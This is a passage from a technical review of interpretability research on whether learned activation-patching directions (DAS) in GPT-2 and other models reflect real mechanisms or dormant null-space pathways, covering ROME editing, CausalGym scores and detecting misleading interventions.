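Removing the null-space component reduces the DAS direction's effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. The row-space component has 91% of the direction's length. A random vector would have only about half its length in this row space, because the three heads read 192 of the 768 dimensions. The gradient direction has 98% of its length there, as expected, since the gradient comes from the heads' own query matrices. The 91% is more informative because DAS is fitted without specifying those heads.

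The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.78. This can't be an artefact of shared null-space components, which are too small. With these lengths, the formula for splitting a cosine gives

$$0.78 \approx 0.89\,\cos(\text{row-space components}) + 0.08\,\cos(\text{null-space components}),$$

so the cosine of the row-space components must lie between 0.78 and 0.97. Two quite different methods have found directions that the name movers treat in much the same way.

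Makelov and colleagues also checked which components write to the DAS direction. Among the heads, only the S-Inhibition heads add an amount that depends on the order of the names. The layer 8 MLP's contribution does not depend on that order, although patching the MLP's own DAS direction makes it write roughly along the residual-stream DAS direction. The signal therefore arrives where the circuit analysis predicts and leaves through the predicted heads, which is much stronger evidence than the size of the patch's effect.

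*Whose Effect Is It?* reports that the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%. The MLP direction does too, so exceeding the whole-state effect isn't enough to show that a direction is misleading.

### Why the residual stream is less exposed

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS at bottlenecks, especially in the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position must pass through the residual stream there, so none of it can bypass a patch at that position. The MLP is not a bottleneck, because the position signal can bypass it through the residual stream and the model can do the task with or without it.

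In the conference version of the paper (ICLR 2024), Makelov and colleagues make the stronger claim that the directions they found in the residual stream cannot be both causal and dormant, because the residual stream is a full bottleneck.

A bottleneck ensures that there is a genuine signal for DAS to find, but not that DAS will find only that signal. The hidden layer of the toy network is also a full bottleneck, yet patching its mixed direction works through a dormant unit. The good evidence for the residual-stream direction comes from the measurements above.

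The residual stream at the last token is also a bottleneck only for that position. Later heads read from earlier tokens too, and the patch doesn't change those. This seems not to matter for this task, because Wu and colleagues reached an accuracy of only 3% when they trained a DAS direction on the 16 preceding tokens together at layer 7.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches in the residual stream, partly because of this advice. Unlike DAS, it looks for subspaces whose contents are as independent of each other as possible, without regard to what patching them does. In the toy network, this would rule out both the mixed direction and unit 3, because the value of each can be predicted exactly from the other hidden coordinates (units 1 and 3 always agree). The natural choice would be $(1,0,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction along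 which the hidden states vary.

### Random weights and larger subspaces

The layer 8 MLP may help with the task in a way that the circuit analysis missed. To test this, Makelov and colleagues built an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs had about the same norm as the real one's. They ran it alongside the real MLP, because replacing the real one might have damaged the model. They then trained a DAS direction on the random MLP's hidden activations, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output.

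The direction Makelov and colleagues found in the random MLP lowered the logit difference even more than the one in the real MLP. A random MLP only scrambles its input from the residual stream, but its output still differs between the two prompts. The researchers conclude that the direction depends less on what the MLP contains than on where it is in the network.

Another possibility is that the MLP represents name position in many dimensions, so a single direction is misleading. To test this, they repeated the search with 100-dimensional subspaces. To remove the part of the effect that depends on null-space components, they split each of the 100 basis vectors into its null-space and row-space components and patched the subspace spanned by all of these components.

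| Site | FLDD, 100 dimensions | FLDD after splitting | Interchange accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | 62% | 17% | 13%, 2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 190% | 200% | 89%, 86% |

The split subspace contains the original one, but patching it in the MLP has much less effect than patching the original alone. Similarly, patching units 1 and 2 together has no effect in the toy network.

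For the residual stream, "null" in this test refers to the queries of only one name mover, so the test is less demanding than the earlier one, which used three. The MLP's interchange accuracy of 13% is higher than the 4.2% that Wu and colleagues dismissed, but far below the residual stream's.

### Should we expect this in other MLPs?

Makelov and colleagues argue that a direction like this probably exists in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Suppose an early component writes a feature along a residual-stream direction $r$, a later one reads it, and the MLP plays no part. For such a direction to exist, the MLP's hidden layer needs to contain two things.

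The first is a dormant direction that can imitate the signal. In GPT-2 Small, the down-projection $W_{\text{out}}$ has full rank, so $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{out}}^{+}r = r$. Moving the hidden activation along $W_{\text{out}}^{+}r$ therefore makes the MLP write along $r$. If the MLP doesn't contribute to the signal, hidden activations on natural inputs should vary little along this direction.

The hidden layer must also have a null-space direction along which inputs with and without the feature differ. The MLP takes the residual stream as input, so it receives the feature even if it doesn't use it. Its input matrix also has full rank, so the first multiplication preserves the feature. The nonlinear function could in principle destroy the feature, and whether it does has to be tested experimentally.

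In GPT-2 Small, a linear classifier trained on the MLP's hidden activations could usually tell whether a random direction had been added to or subtracted from the residual stream. It was right 87% of the time on average when the added vector had 1% of the length of the residual stream, and 99.6% of the time at 10%. A second test measured only the null-space components of the hidden activations. In every layer but the first, the geometry of the activations before the nonlinear function predicted about 80% or more of the variance in the geometry of their null-space components afterwards. Most of what enters an MLP apparently leaves a trace in the part of its hidden layer that the down-projection ignores.

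The weakest step is the assumption that the MLP doesn't help pass on the feature. If it does, $W_{\text{out}}^{+}r$ may not be dormant, and a successful patch could be genuine. The size of the effect also doesn't follow from the argument. Makelov and colleagues call the argument informal in the conference version and say they have not proved that the effect is common.

Makelov and colleagues fitted a DAS direction at every layer of GPT-2 Small, in both the MLPs and the residual stream. The effect on held-out prompts was largest at layer 8 and large in neighbouring layers, which pass the position signal on to later layers. They had expected that training on prompts with only two names would let DAS find a working direction in any layer. DAS did overfit, scoring much better on the training prompts than on new ones, but the effect in distant layers stayed small. So DAS can't produce a strong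 effect at every layer, at least with a single direction and this task.

### Changing facts in GPT-2 XL

The second set of experiments used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 40 pairs of facts that the model recalls correctly. The two facts in each pair share a relation, such as the city where a landmark stands. For each pair and each MLP layer, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to make the model give one fact's answer to the other's prompt, for example "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. They patched at the last token of the subject's name, where earlier work suggests the model retrieves the fact.

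The patches very often changed the answer. Patching only the row-space component did not, and neither did patching the entire hidden layer. The pattern is the same as in GPT-2 Small, but stronger.

Wu and colleagues reject the design of this experiment. They argue that a direction trained and tested on the same single pair will probably fail on every other fact. They also point out that the experiment matches the network to an uninteresting algorithm, which always returns the answer from its one source prompt. They suspect many directions could implement that algorithm, and want DAS trained on many examples and tested on new ones.

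Algebra supports their suspicion. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two hidden activations, with null-space component $\Delta_{\text{null}}$. Take any unit vector $m$ in the row space that is perpendicular to $\Delta$, and patch along an equal mix of $m$ and the direction of $\Delta_{\text{null}}$. The MLP's output then changes by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \Delta_{\text{null}}\rVert\, W_{\text{out}}\,m.$$

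We are free to choose $m$, and $W_{\text{out}}$ has full rank, so this change can point in almost any direction in the residual stream. With a single pair of prompts, a direction that pushes towards the desired answer therefore exists almost regardless of what the MLP stores, though the push may not be strong enough.

DAS appears to have found something close to this construction. In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between $\Delta$ and the null-space component of the learned direction, so at least about 81% of the squared length of $\Delta$ lies in the null space. This share isn't unusual, because the down-projection maps three quarters of the hidden dimensions to zero.

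Overfitting and the dormant pathway are therefore compatible explanations of this result, because the dormant pathway lets DAS fit a single pair so easily. But the overfitting objection limits what we can conclude about careful uses of DAS. A direction that had to work for hundreds of facts would need a null-space component that separates all of them in the right way, and these experiments don't show that one exists. The GPT-2 Small experiment is better evidence on this point because its direction worked on new names and a new template.

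### The link to editing facts

The fact experiments also bear on a puzzle about model editing. Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding a simple matrix to one MLP's down-projection:

$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + a\,b^\top.$$

This rank-one edit adds $(b^\top x)\,a$ to the MLP's output for a hidden activation $x$, so $b$ detects the subject and $a$ pushes the model towards the new answer. Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to locate the fact and choose which layers to edit. But Hase and colleagues (2023) found that editing can work just as well in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

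Makelov and colleagues first show that every patch along a direction $v$ has a matching rank-one edit. A patch from prompt B into prompt A changes the MLP's output by some fixed vector $a$. For any $b$ with $b^\top h_A = 1$, the edit built from $a$ and $b$ changes the output on prompt A by the same amount at the patched token. The edit also applies to every other token, but in practice the edits succeeded about as often as the patches. Finding an edit to match a patch is not very revealing, since a rank-one edit can match any change to the output at a single token.

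The reverse direction says more about the null space. An ordinary patch can't imitate a ROME edit, because $v$ has length 1 and the resulting change is too small. So Makelov and colleagues allow $v$ to have any length and replace $x$ with $x - (v^\top x)\,v$. They choose

$$v = \alpha\,W_{\text{out}}^{+}\,a + u, \qquad W_{\text{out}}\,u = 0,$$

which changes the MLP's output by $-\alpha\,(v^\top x)\,a$. Like the edit, this is a multiple of $a$. The null-space component $u$ has no direct effect on the output, but it does affect the number $v^\top x$. They choose $u$ and $\alpha$ to make the multiple as close as possible to the edit's $b^\top x$.

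In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the imitation was close to the original edits on all their measures. One of these was the rewrite score,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means that the model has become certain of it. When they removed $u$ from $v$, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. The shorter vector still pushes the output along $a$, so the failure must come from the number that multiplies it. Nearly all of that number had come from the null-space component.

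This suggests why an edit can work even in a layer that did not store the fact. The original down-projection maps $u$ to zero, but activations along $u$ still depend on which subject the prompt mentions. An edit whose $b$ has a component along $u$ makes the MLP's output depend on this previously discarded information.

Makelov and colleagues don't count this as a fault in ROME, because ROME is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Their explanation is plausible, but they removed the null-space component only from their imitation of the ROME edits, not from the edits themselves. They also measured only the edited fact and the overall disturbance to the MLP's output, and didn't check whether related facts changed as they should.

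### What changed in the conference version

In the ICLR version, which Geiger co-authored, Makelov and colleagues kept the GPT-2 Small results and the central claim, but in the abstract they now attribute the problem to "naïve approaches to subspace interventions". They add in the introduction that the effect seems strongest when a method overfits to a small dataset. This brings them somewhat closer to Wu and colleagues, whose main complaint about the fact experiments was overfitting.

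The comparison between the two tasks fits that statement. The GPT-2 XL directions, each trained on one pair, usually changed the answer, while the GPT-2 Small direction, trained on hundreds of pairs, rarely did. But the tasks and models also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of pairs. A better test would be to train fact directions on increasing numbers of pairs and measure how their effect on new pairs changes.

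The conference version keeps the proof that every patch has a matching edit, but omits the 100-dimensional experiment and the imitation of ROME with its rewrite scores. It refers readers to the longer version, so the omissions may only reflect the page limit. The caption of its GPT-2 Small results table describes the FLDD scale backwards. By the formula in the text, which is correct, 0% means no change.

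## Why can a learned direction change the output more than the whole state does?

Patching one direction can change the output more than patching the whole state if the rest of the difference between the two inputs' states shifts the output the opposite way. For example, patching the DAS direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue in *Whose Effect Is It?* that such an excess comes mostly from the direction's training objective, and their experiments support this well. A larger effect therefore doesn't show that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly than the whole state does.

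### The effects of the parts add up

As before, $\Delta = h_A - h_B$ is the difference between the two inputs' states. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output (here a logit difference) with respect to the state. To first order, replacing the whole state changes the output by $g^\top\Delta$. Patching along a unit vector $d$ moves the state by $(d^\top\Delta)\,d$, so it changes the output by

$$e(d) = (g^\top d)(d^\top \Delta).$$

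Now take perpendicular unit vectors $d_1, \dots, d_n$ that span the space. The movements along them add up to $\Delta$, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole state:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(d_i) = g^\top \Delta.$$

One direction therefore exceeds the whole state exactly when the effects of the other directions sum to a negative number.

For example, in the network with three hidden units, patching from input 5 into input 1 along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ raises the output by 4, patching along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ lowers it by 4, and patching unit 3 raises it by 4. These effects add up to 4, the same as the effect of patching the whole hidden state.

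### The best direction for one pair of inputs

Let $\theta$ be the angle between $g$ and $\Delta$. The best $d$ lies in the plane of these two vectors, because a component outside the plane uses up some of $d$'s length and adds nothing to either factor. If $d$ is at an angle $\varphi$ from $\Delta$, measured towards $g$, its effect is

$$e(d) = \lVert g\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\varphi\,\cos(\theta-\varphi) = \tfrac12\lVert g\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\bigl(\cos\theta + \cos(2\varphi-\theta)\bigr).$$

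This is largest at $\varphi = \theta/2$, where $d$ points halfway between $\Delta$ and $g$:

$$e_{\max} = \tfrac12\bigl(g^\top\Delta + \lVert g\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert\bigr).$$

Dividing by the whole-state effect gives a ratio of $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\cos\theta)$. The table sets $\lVert g\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert = 1$.

| Angle between $g$ and $\Delta$ | Whole state | Best direction | Everything else | Best direction ÷ whole state |
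|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.59 | −0.41 | 3.4 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | – |

When $\Delta$ and $g$ are 60° apart, a patch along the best direction moves the state only 87% as far as replacing it does, but 1.5 times as far along $g$. It does this by moving the state partly in a direction in which the two inputs do not differ. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, whenever the whole-state effect is positive, a direction can exceed it only through a component perpendicular to $\Delta$. A larger effect is therefore not evidence of a cleaner representation. Patching along $\Delta$ transfers the entire difference between the inputs and has the same effect as replacing the whole state.

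When $\Delta$ and $g$ are at 90°, the direction of $\Delta$ is disconnected to first order and the direction of $g$ is dormant, so replacing the whole state has no effect. The direction that changes the output most is an equal mix of the two, as in the dormant-pathway effect. At smaller angles, replacing the whole state does have an effect, and the same kind of mixing enlarges it.

In the network with three hidden units, $g = (0,2,1)$ and $\Delta$ is a multiple of $(1,0,1)$, so the angle is about 72° and the ratio is $\tfrac12(1+\sqrt{10})$, or 2.1. The best direction is about $(0.44, 0.55, 0.71)$. Patching along this direction from input 5 into input 1 gives the hidden state $(3, 2.5, 4.3)$ and an output of 9.3, whereas input 5 gives an output of 5. The result is exact because the network is linear.

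### One direction for many inputs

DAS has to find one direction for many pairs of inputs. The average effect of $d$ is $d^\top M d$, where $M$ is the average of $\tfrac12(g\Delta^\top + \Delta g^\top)$ over pairs. The largest eigenvalue of $M$ is the largest average effect of any direction, and the eigenvalues sum to the average whole-state effect.

If every pair has the same gradient direction, the angle formula still holds, with averages in place of $g$ and $\Delta$. But if different pairs need different directions, even the best single direction may change the output less than the whole state does. Suppose $g = \Delta = (1,0)$ for half of the pairs and $(0,1)$ for the rest. The whole-state effect is always 1, but no single direction has an average effect above 0.5. Similarly, when the indirect object task uses twenty names instead of two, the best single direction has less effect than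 the whole state in every model that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested.

### Changing only the objective

To find how much of an excess is due to training, we need to know the effect that the model produces by itself. This is easy at the readout, the last layer's output at the last token, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it. Replacing the whole state there with the state from another input has exactly the same effect on the output as replacing the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this effect $T$. A patch at the readout with an effect larger than $T$ moves the output further than switching to the other input would.

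They trained single DAS directions at the readout of fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The 90 tasks included choosing a singular or plural verb, completing a film review and naming a city's language. One objective was cross-entropy, which rewards any increase in the probability of the other input's answer until the model is almost certain of it. Another was the squared difference between the patch's effect and $T$ for each pair.

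With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. With squared error and the same initial directions, the median distance from $T$ was 3%.

The formula also predicted how far a direction could go before any training. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change of state was 79.7°, for which the formula gives a maximum of 3.3 times $T$. The angle measured on training pairs predicted the largest effect on test pairs with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. (These figures leave out Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its logits.)

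Training with cross-entropy usually produced an effect somewhat below the maximum. This loss falls little when an already improbable original answer becomes less likely, which explains most of the cases in which a direction could have exceeded $T$ but the one DAS found did not. In these cases the original answer was "ever", with a median probability below 1%.

DAS exceeded $T$ in all 84 cases even when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the noun's number between paired sentences for verb agreement. Some other pairs also changed the noun itself, for example from "senators" to "minister", and this second difference could have pulled the output back and made $T$ too low a reference.

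The excess also persists on new inputs. On held-out prompts from one benchmark, DAS exceeded $T$ in 223 of the 224 cases where a direction could do so. An excess common to all inputs also appears on new ones. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction, but usually because no single direction could then exceed $T$.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm perfectly to any network, and reports near-perfect accuracy even in networks with random weights. It suggests using linear maps when there is reason to think that the features are linear. Restricting DAS to linear directions does not prevent the problem in this section, however, because even a single linear direction can change the output more than the whole state does.

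### Inside the network

At most sites before the readout, a patch can change only part of what reaches the output, so we have to measure the whole-state effect there. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in six models with up to 1 billion parameters, at one token in one layer at a time. DAS trained with cross-entropy significantly exceeded the whole-state effect at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the input change could reach. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of $T$.

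For example, in a review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", replacing Qwen2.5-0.5B's whole state at "cherished" after layer 10 produced about a tenth of $T$, while patching only the DAS direction there produced 86% of $T$.

Nearly all of that excess passed through attention. When the researchers forced every later head to keep the attention weights it had without the patch, the DAS effect fell to 9% of $T$. Across all sites, fixing the weights this way removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the total whole-state effect.

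The same algebra explains how a direction can raise attention. Let $a$ be the gradient of a head's score for a token with respect to that token's state. Replacing the state changes the score by $a^\top\Delta$, while patching along $d$ changes it by $(a^\top d)(d^\top\Delta)$. So even if the natural difference $\Delta$ leaves the score unchanged, patching along a direction between $a$ and $\Delta$ can raise it. The softmax can then turn a higher score into a large change in attention. A token that receives 1% of a head's attention needs a score increase of about 4.6 to receive half, and information from that token then has much more influence on later states. This account covers only the first layer that reads the site, and it predicted where attention mattered no better than simple measures did.

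Inside the network, too, the size of a trained direction's effect depended on the training target. Directions trained with a squared error to match $T$ usually changed the output more than the whole state did, because $T$ is the effect of the entire input and each direction acts at only one site. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used the same error to match the site's own whole-state effect, the trained direction's effect was close to it.

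A direction can also exceed the whole-state effect without being trained. The difference of means produced 0.88 times the total whole-state effect and the average gradient produced 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them produced 2.11 times. The excess therefore depends on which direction we choose, and training with cross-entropy is one way to choose a direction that produces it.

### Re-reading the CausalGym scores

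The excess also affects how we should read rankings of methods. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia models. It scored each patch by how much it shifted the log odds towards the other sentence's answer, took the best position in each layer, and averaged over layers. DAS scored highest by a wide margin. But DAS can also make a model produce arbitrary answers, so the paper added a second score, selectivity, which adjusts for performance on a control task with arbitrary labels. These are the averages for Pythia-1b.

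| Method | Effect in log odds | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Selectivity adjusts for a whole task, but it doesn't show what the model produces at a particular site. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore divided the published effects by those of whole-state patching, which the benchmark also reports. The median ratio for DAS was 2.1 to 3.1, depending on model size, while the ratios for the other methods rarely exceeded 1.

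They also found that the released code swaps the token positions of the two sentences, so it often patches the wrong token on 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this error in five of the smaller models, the score for the difference of means rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, while retrained DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as much. The difference of means had looked weak partly because of the error and partly because the ranking gives higher scores to effects larger than the model's own.

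The excess can also mislead someone who uses DAS to trace where information goes. In one task, a sentence begins with either "No" or "The", which determines whether "any" or "some" fits later. In layers 6 to 8 of Pythia-1b, patching the DAS direction at the first word had 1.1 to 1.4 times the effect of replacing the input. Patching the whole state there had at most 6% of the effect of replacing the input, because the model had already moved the information to later words.

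### A check in three steps

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting a learned effect together with the whole-state effect at the same site:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching, with a confidence interval. Inside the network, patch the site alone and also together with one other part of the sentence, and use whichever gives the site the larger contribution. At the readout, the whole-state effect is exactly $T$.
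2. Report the learned effect divided by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the learned effect is reliably above zero but the whole-state effect is not, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

In each case, they also repeat the learned patch with the attention weights held fixed. The check requires no gradients and at most five patched runs per test pair at each site. The table shows the film review results as multiples of $T$.

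| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Learned effect with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 0.006 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

A ratio below 1 does not count against a direction, because the site may contribute more together with another word than it does alone.

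In GPT-2 Small, the direction in the layer 8 MLP fails the third step because its effect was 46.7%, while the whole MLP's was −8%. The well-supported residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than the whole state, with a ratio of 1.14, so a larger effect doesn't show that a direction is wrong.

A ratio of 1 doesn't show that a direction is right, either. The mixed direction in the network with three hidden units has a ratio of exactly 1, and the check detects it only if we treat units 1 and 2 as a separate component.

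Whole-state patching can also miss features that cancel each other. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the rest of the model receives only the net effect. This is a good answer if we are asking what a site contributes on these inputs, but it does not rule out the hidden causal structure that Wu and colleagues want to find. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave that question of interpretation open.

### Why a learned direction keeps a null-space component

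The formula shows that an objective rewarding larger effects can favour a direction with a large null-space component. If the reader is the logit difference between two answers, then to first order it changes only with movement along $g$, so every direction perpendicular to $g$ is null for it. When $g$ and $\Delta$ are 80° apart, the null shares and effects are as follows.

| Direction | Null share | Effect ÷ whole-state effect |
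|---|---|---|
| Along $\Delta$ | 97% | 1 |
| Halfway between $\Delta$ and $g$ | 41% | 3.4 |
| Along $g$ | 0% | 1 |

The null-space component of the halfway direction accounts for 83% of the distance that the patch measures between the two inputs, and the row-space component converts that distance into a change in the output. The size of the null share doesn't indicate whether a direction will change the output more than the whole state does, since the directions with the largest and smallest shares in the table both match the whole state's effect.

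This also affects the row-space test. If we remove the null-space component of the halfway direction and rescale the rest to length 1, we get the direction of $g$, and the effect falls from 3.4 to 1. The drop shows how much the direction's effect exceeded the whole state's, and doesn't mean that the model fails to carry the concept at that site.

The residual-stream results in GPT-2 Small fit this pattern. Removing the null-space component lowered the DAS direction's effect from 140.7% to 127.5%, close to the whole state's 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to maximise a difference in logits, which rewards a larger effect without limit, so the objective alone could explain why the direction's effect exceeded the whole state's. These results are only suggestive, because heads other than the three name movers could respond to the removed component.

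### Where the first-order analysis stops holding

The formulas are accurate at the readout of most models because little computation follows it. Gemma-2-9B is an exception because it passes its final logits through a function that flattens large values. The best direction exceeded the first-order maximum in 47 of 71 tasks with that function and in none without it.

The formulas are less reliable inside the network. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, and holding attention fixed removed 85% of its effect there. The predicted and measured excesses had an average rank correlation of only 0.62. The comparison with whole-state patching is still valid at these sites because it uses two measured effects and no first-order approximation.

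The additive result also requires perpendicular parts, so it does not apply to the overlapping decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder. All of these experiments patched base models, which have no instruction tuning. Adding a steering vector differs from patching because its strength does not depend on how far apart two inputs are, so we cannot use the measured ratios to determine how much of a steering vector's effect is excess.

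## Can harmless and misleading interventions be told apart?

Researchers can now catch some misleading interventions, but not all. How far a patch moves an activation from its natural values is a poor guide to whether the patch worked through the model's usual mechanism. Checking whether later neurons take unnatural values, and whether the model's answer depends on those values, helps more. But this check often misses patches that rely on unnatural combinations of values that are each natural.

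### How interventions leave the natural distribution

Researchers interpreting a patch usually assume that the model could have reached the patched state by itself. Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual coordinates generally breaks this assumption. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, with one activation at the right edge and another at the top. Taking the horizontal coordinate from the first and the vertical from the second gives a point $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc. To rule out such points, every combination of the coordinates' natural values must itself be natural. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes have this property.

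They also measured the problem in language models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added difference-of-means vectors to activations and, separately, replaced activations with their reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder. In another Llama-based model, they patched activations using a variant of DAS. They compared the resulting activations with natural ones using earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between the natural activations and a comparison set of natural activations.

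Grant and colleagues don't take this as evidence that the methods are invalid. In the network with three hidden units, patching along unit 3 and patching along the mixed direction both created states that no input produces.

### When a divergence is harmless

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it lies in the behavioural null space, the set of shifts that can be added to any activation in a set $X$ without changing the output of a function $\psi$. Usually $\psi$ is the part of the model from the patched layer to the output. Such a divergence is harmless to claims about $\psi$ as a whole, but it could mislead someone studying a layer inside $\psi$.

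Whether a shift is in the behavioural null space depends on the choice of $X$, as a version of their example shows. Suppose the rest of the network uses only the sign of some coordinate, which is 5 on some inputs and 1 on others. Replacing 5 with 1 leaves the output unchanged, though it may create a combination with the other coordinates that never occurs naturally. This shift of −4 is in the behavioural null space if $X$ contains only the inputs that start at 5, but not if $X$ also includes those that start at 1, because subtracting 4 from 1 changes the sign. A test that applies the same shift to a broad set of inputs can therefore reject a harmless patch.

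### When it misleads

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Their example is a small network with four inputs and three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
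\end{aligned}$$

The network outputs "class A" if the three units sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural states, and the difference between the class means is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this vector to the class B states gives the last two rows of the table.

| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
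| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second B, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The same vector turns both B states into A. It changes the first through $u_3$, which no natural state activates, and the second through $u_1$, which the first A state also activates. Judged only by the answers, the two changes look equally successful.

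To confirm that the hidden unit is responsible, Grant and colleagues project the patched state onto the set of weighted averages of natural A states. The unit then switches off and the answer returns to B. But the second success would also disappear under this projection, because both shifted states project to $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the average of the two A states, where all three units are zero. An effect that vanishes under projection may therefore have come from a unit the network normally uses.

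A patch can also mislead without giving any coordinate an unnatural value. In another of their examples, a reader has weights $(1, -1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and the first two coordinates are always equal, so they cancel. The state $(1,1,1,1)$ gives an output of 1, and $(3,3,-1,-1)$ gives −1. Patching only the second coordinate of the second state into the first gives $(1,3,1,1)$, whose output is also −1. The patch therefore reproduces the second state's output through coordinates that normally contribute nothing. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models. Approximate cancellation is harder to dismiss, and checking one coordinate at a time would miss it.

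Some effects appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the first network with a class C and a context signal that favours it. Without the patch, this signal must exceed 1.25 for the network to answer C. After the first B state's patch, the activity in $u_3$ also favours C, and a signal above 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the patch only with signals below 0.75 would see the expected answer, A, every time. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible.

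### Keeping patched states close to natural ones

Their proposed remedy is to train DAS with an additional penalty, the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a patch should give a state with the value $u$ for one variable and $w$ for another. The method averages natural activations that have those values, and calls the result $h_{CL}$. It then penalises the patched state $\hat h$ by

$$\tfrac12\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}).$$

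In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In a small classifier trained on artificial data, Grant and colleagues also tried a version that penalises divergence only along the directions DAS found. Training with this penalty instead of the usual objective cut the earth mover's distance along the two meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The resulting directions also worked better on groups of classes not used to find them.

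The penalty treats harmless and harmful divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues say that reducing divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. They offer only an approximate procedure for telling harmless divergence from harmful. It finds the natural activations nearest to the patched one, fits a low-dimensional subspace through them, and takes the part of the patched activation that lies outside that subspace. It then adds that part to other natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a set tolerance, the procedure labels the divergence harmless.

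*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score other models' answers, uses a simpler rule. It flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the natural mean exceeds 2. This distance measures each direction in units of the activations' spread. A flagged patch counts as pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two runs, and as harmless otherwise.

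Both parts of this rule are doubtful. The first part uses a cutoff of 2, but by the formula given, natural activations in 768 dimensions have a root-mean-square distance of $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28. The cutoff would therefore flag almost everything unless the library rescales the distance. The second part classifies a flagged patch as pernicious whenever its effect is large, even if the patch works through the model's usual mechanism.

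### Planting hidden pathways

To test such methods, we need patches whose true mechanism is known. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such patches by adding hidden pathways to Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. They used two tasks. In the agreement task, the model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

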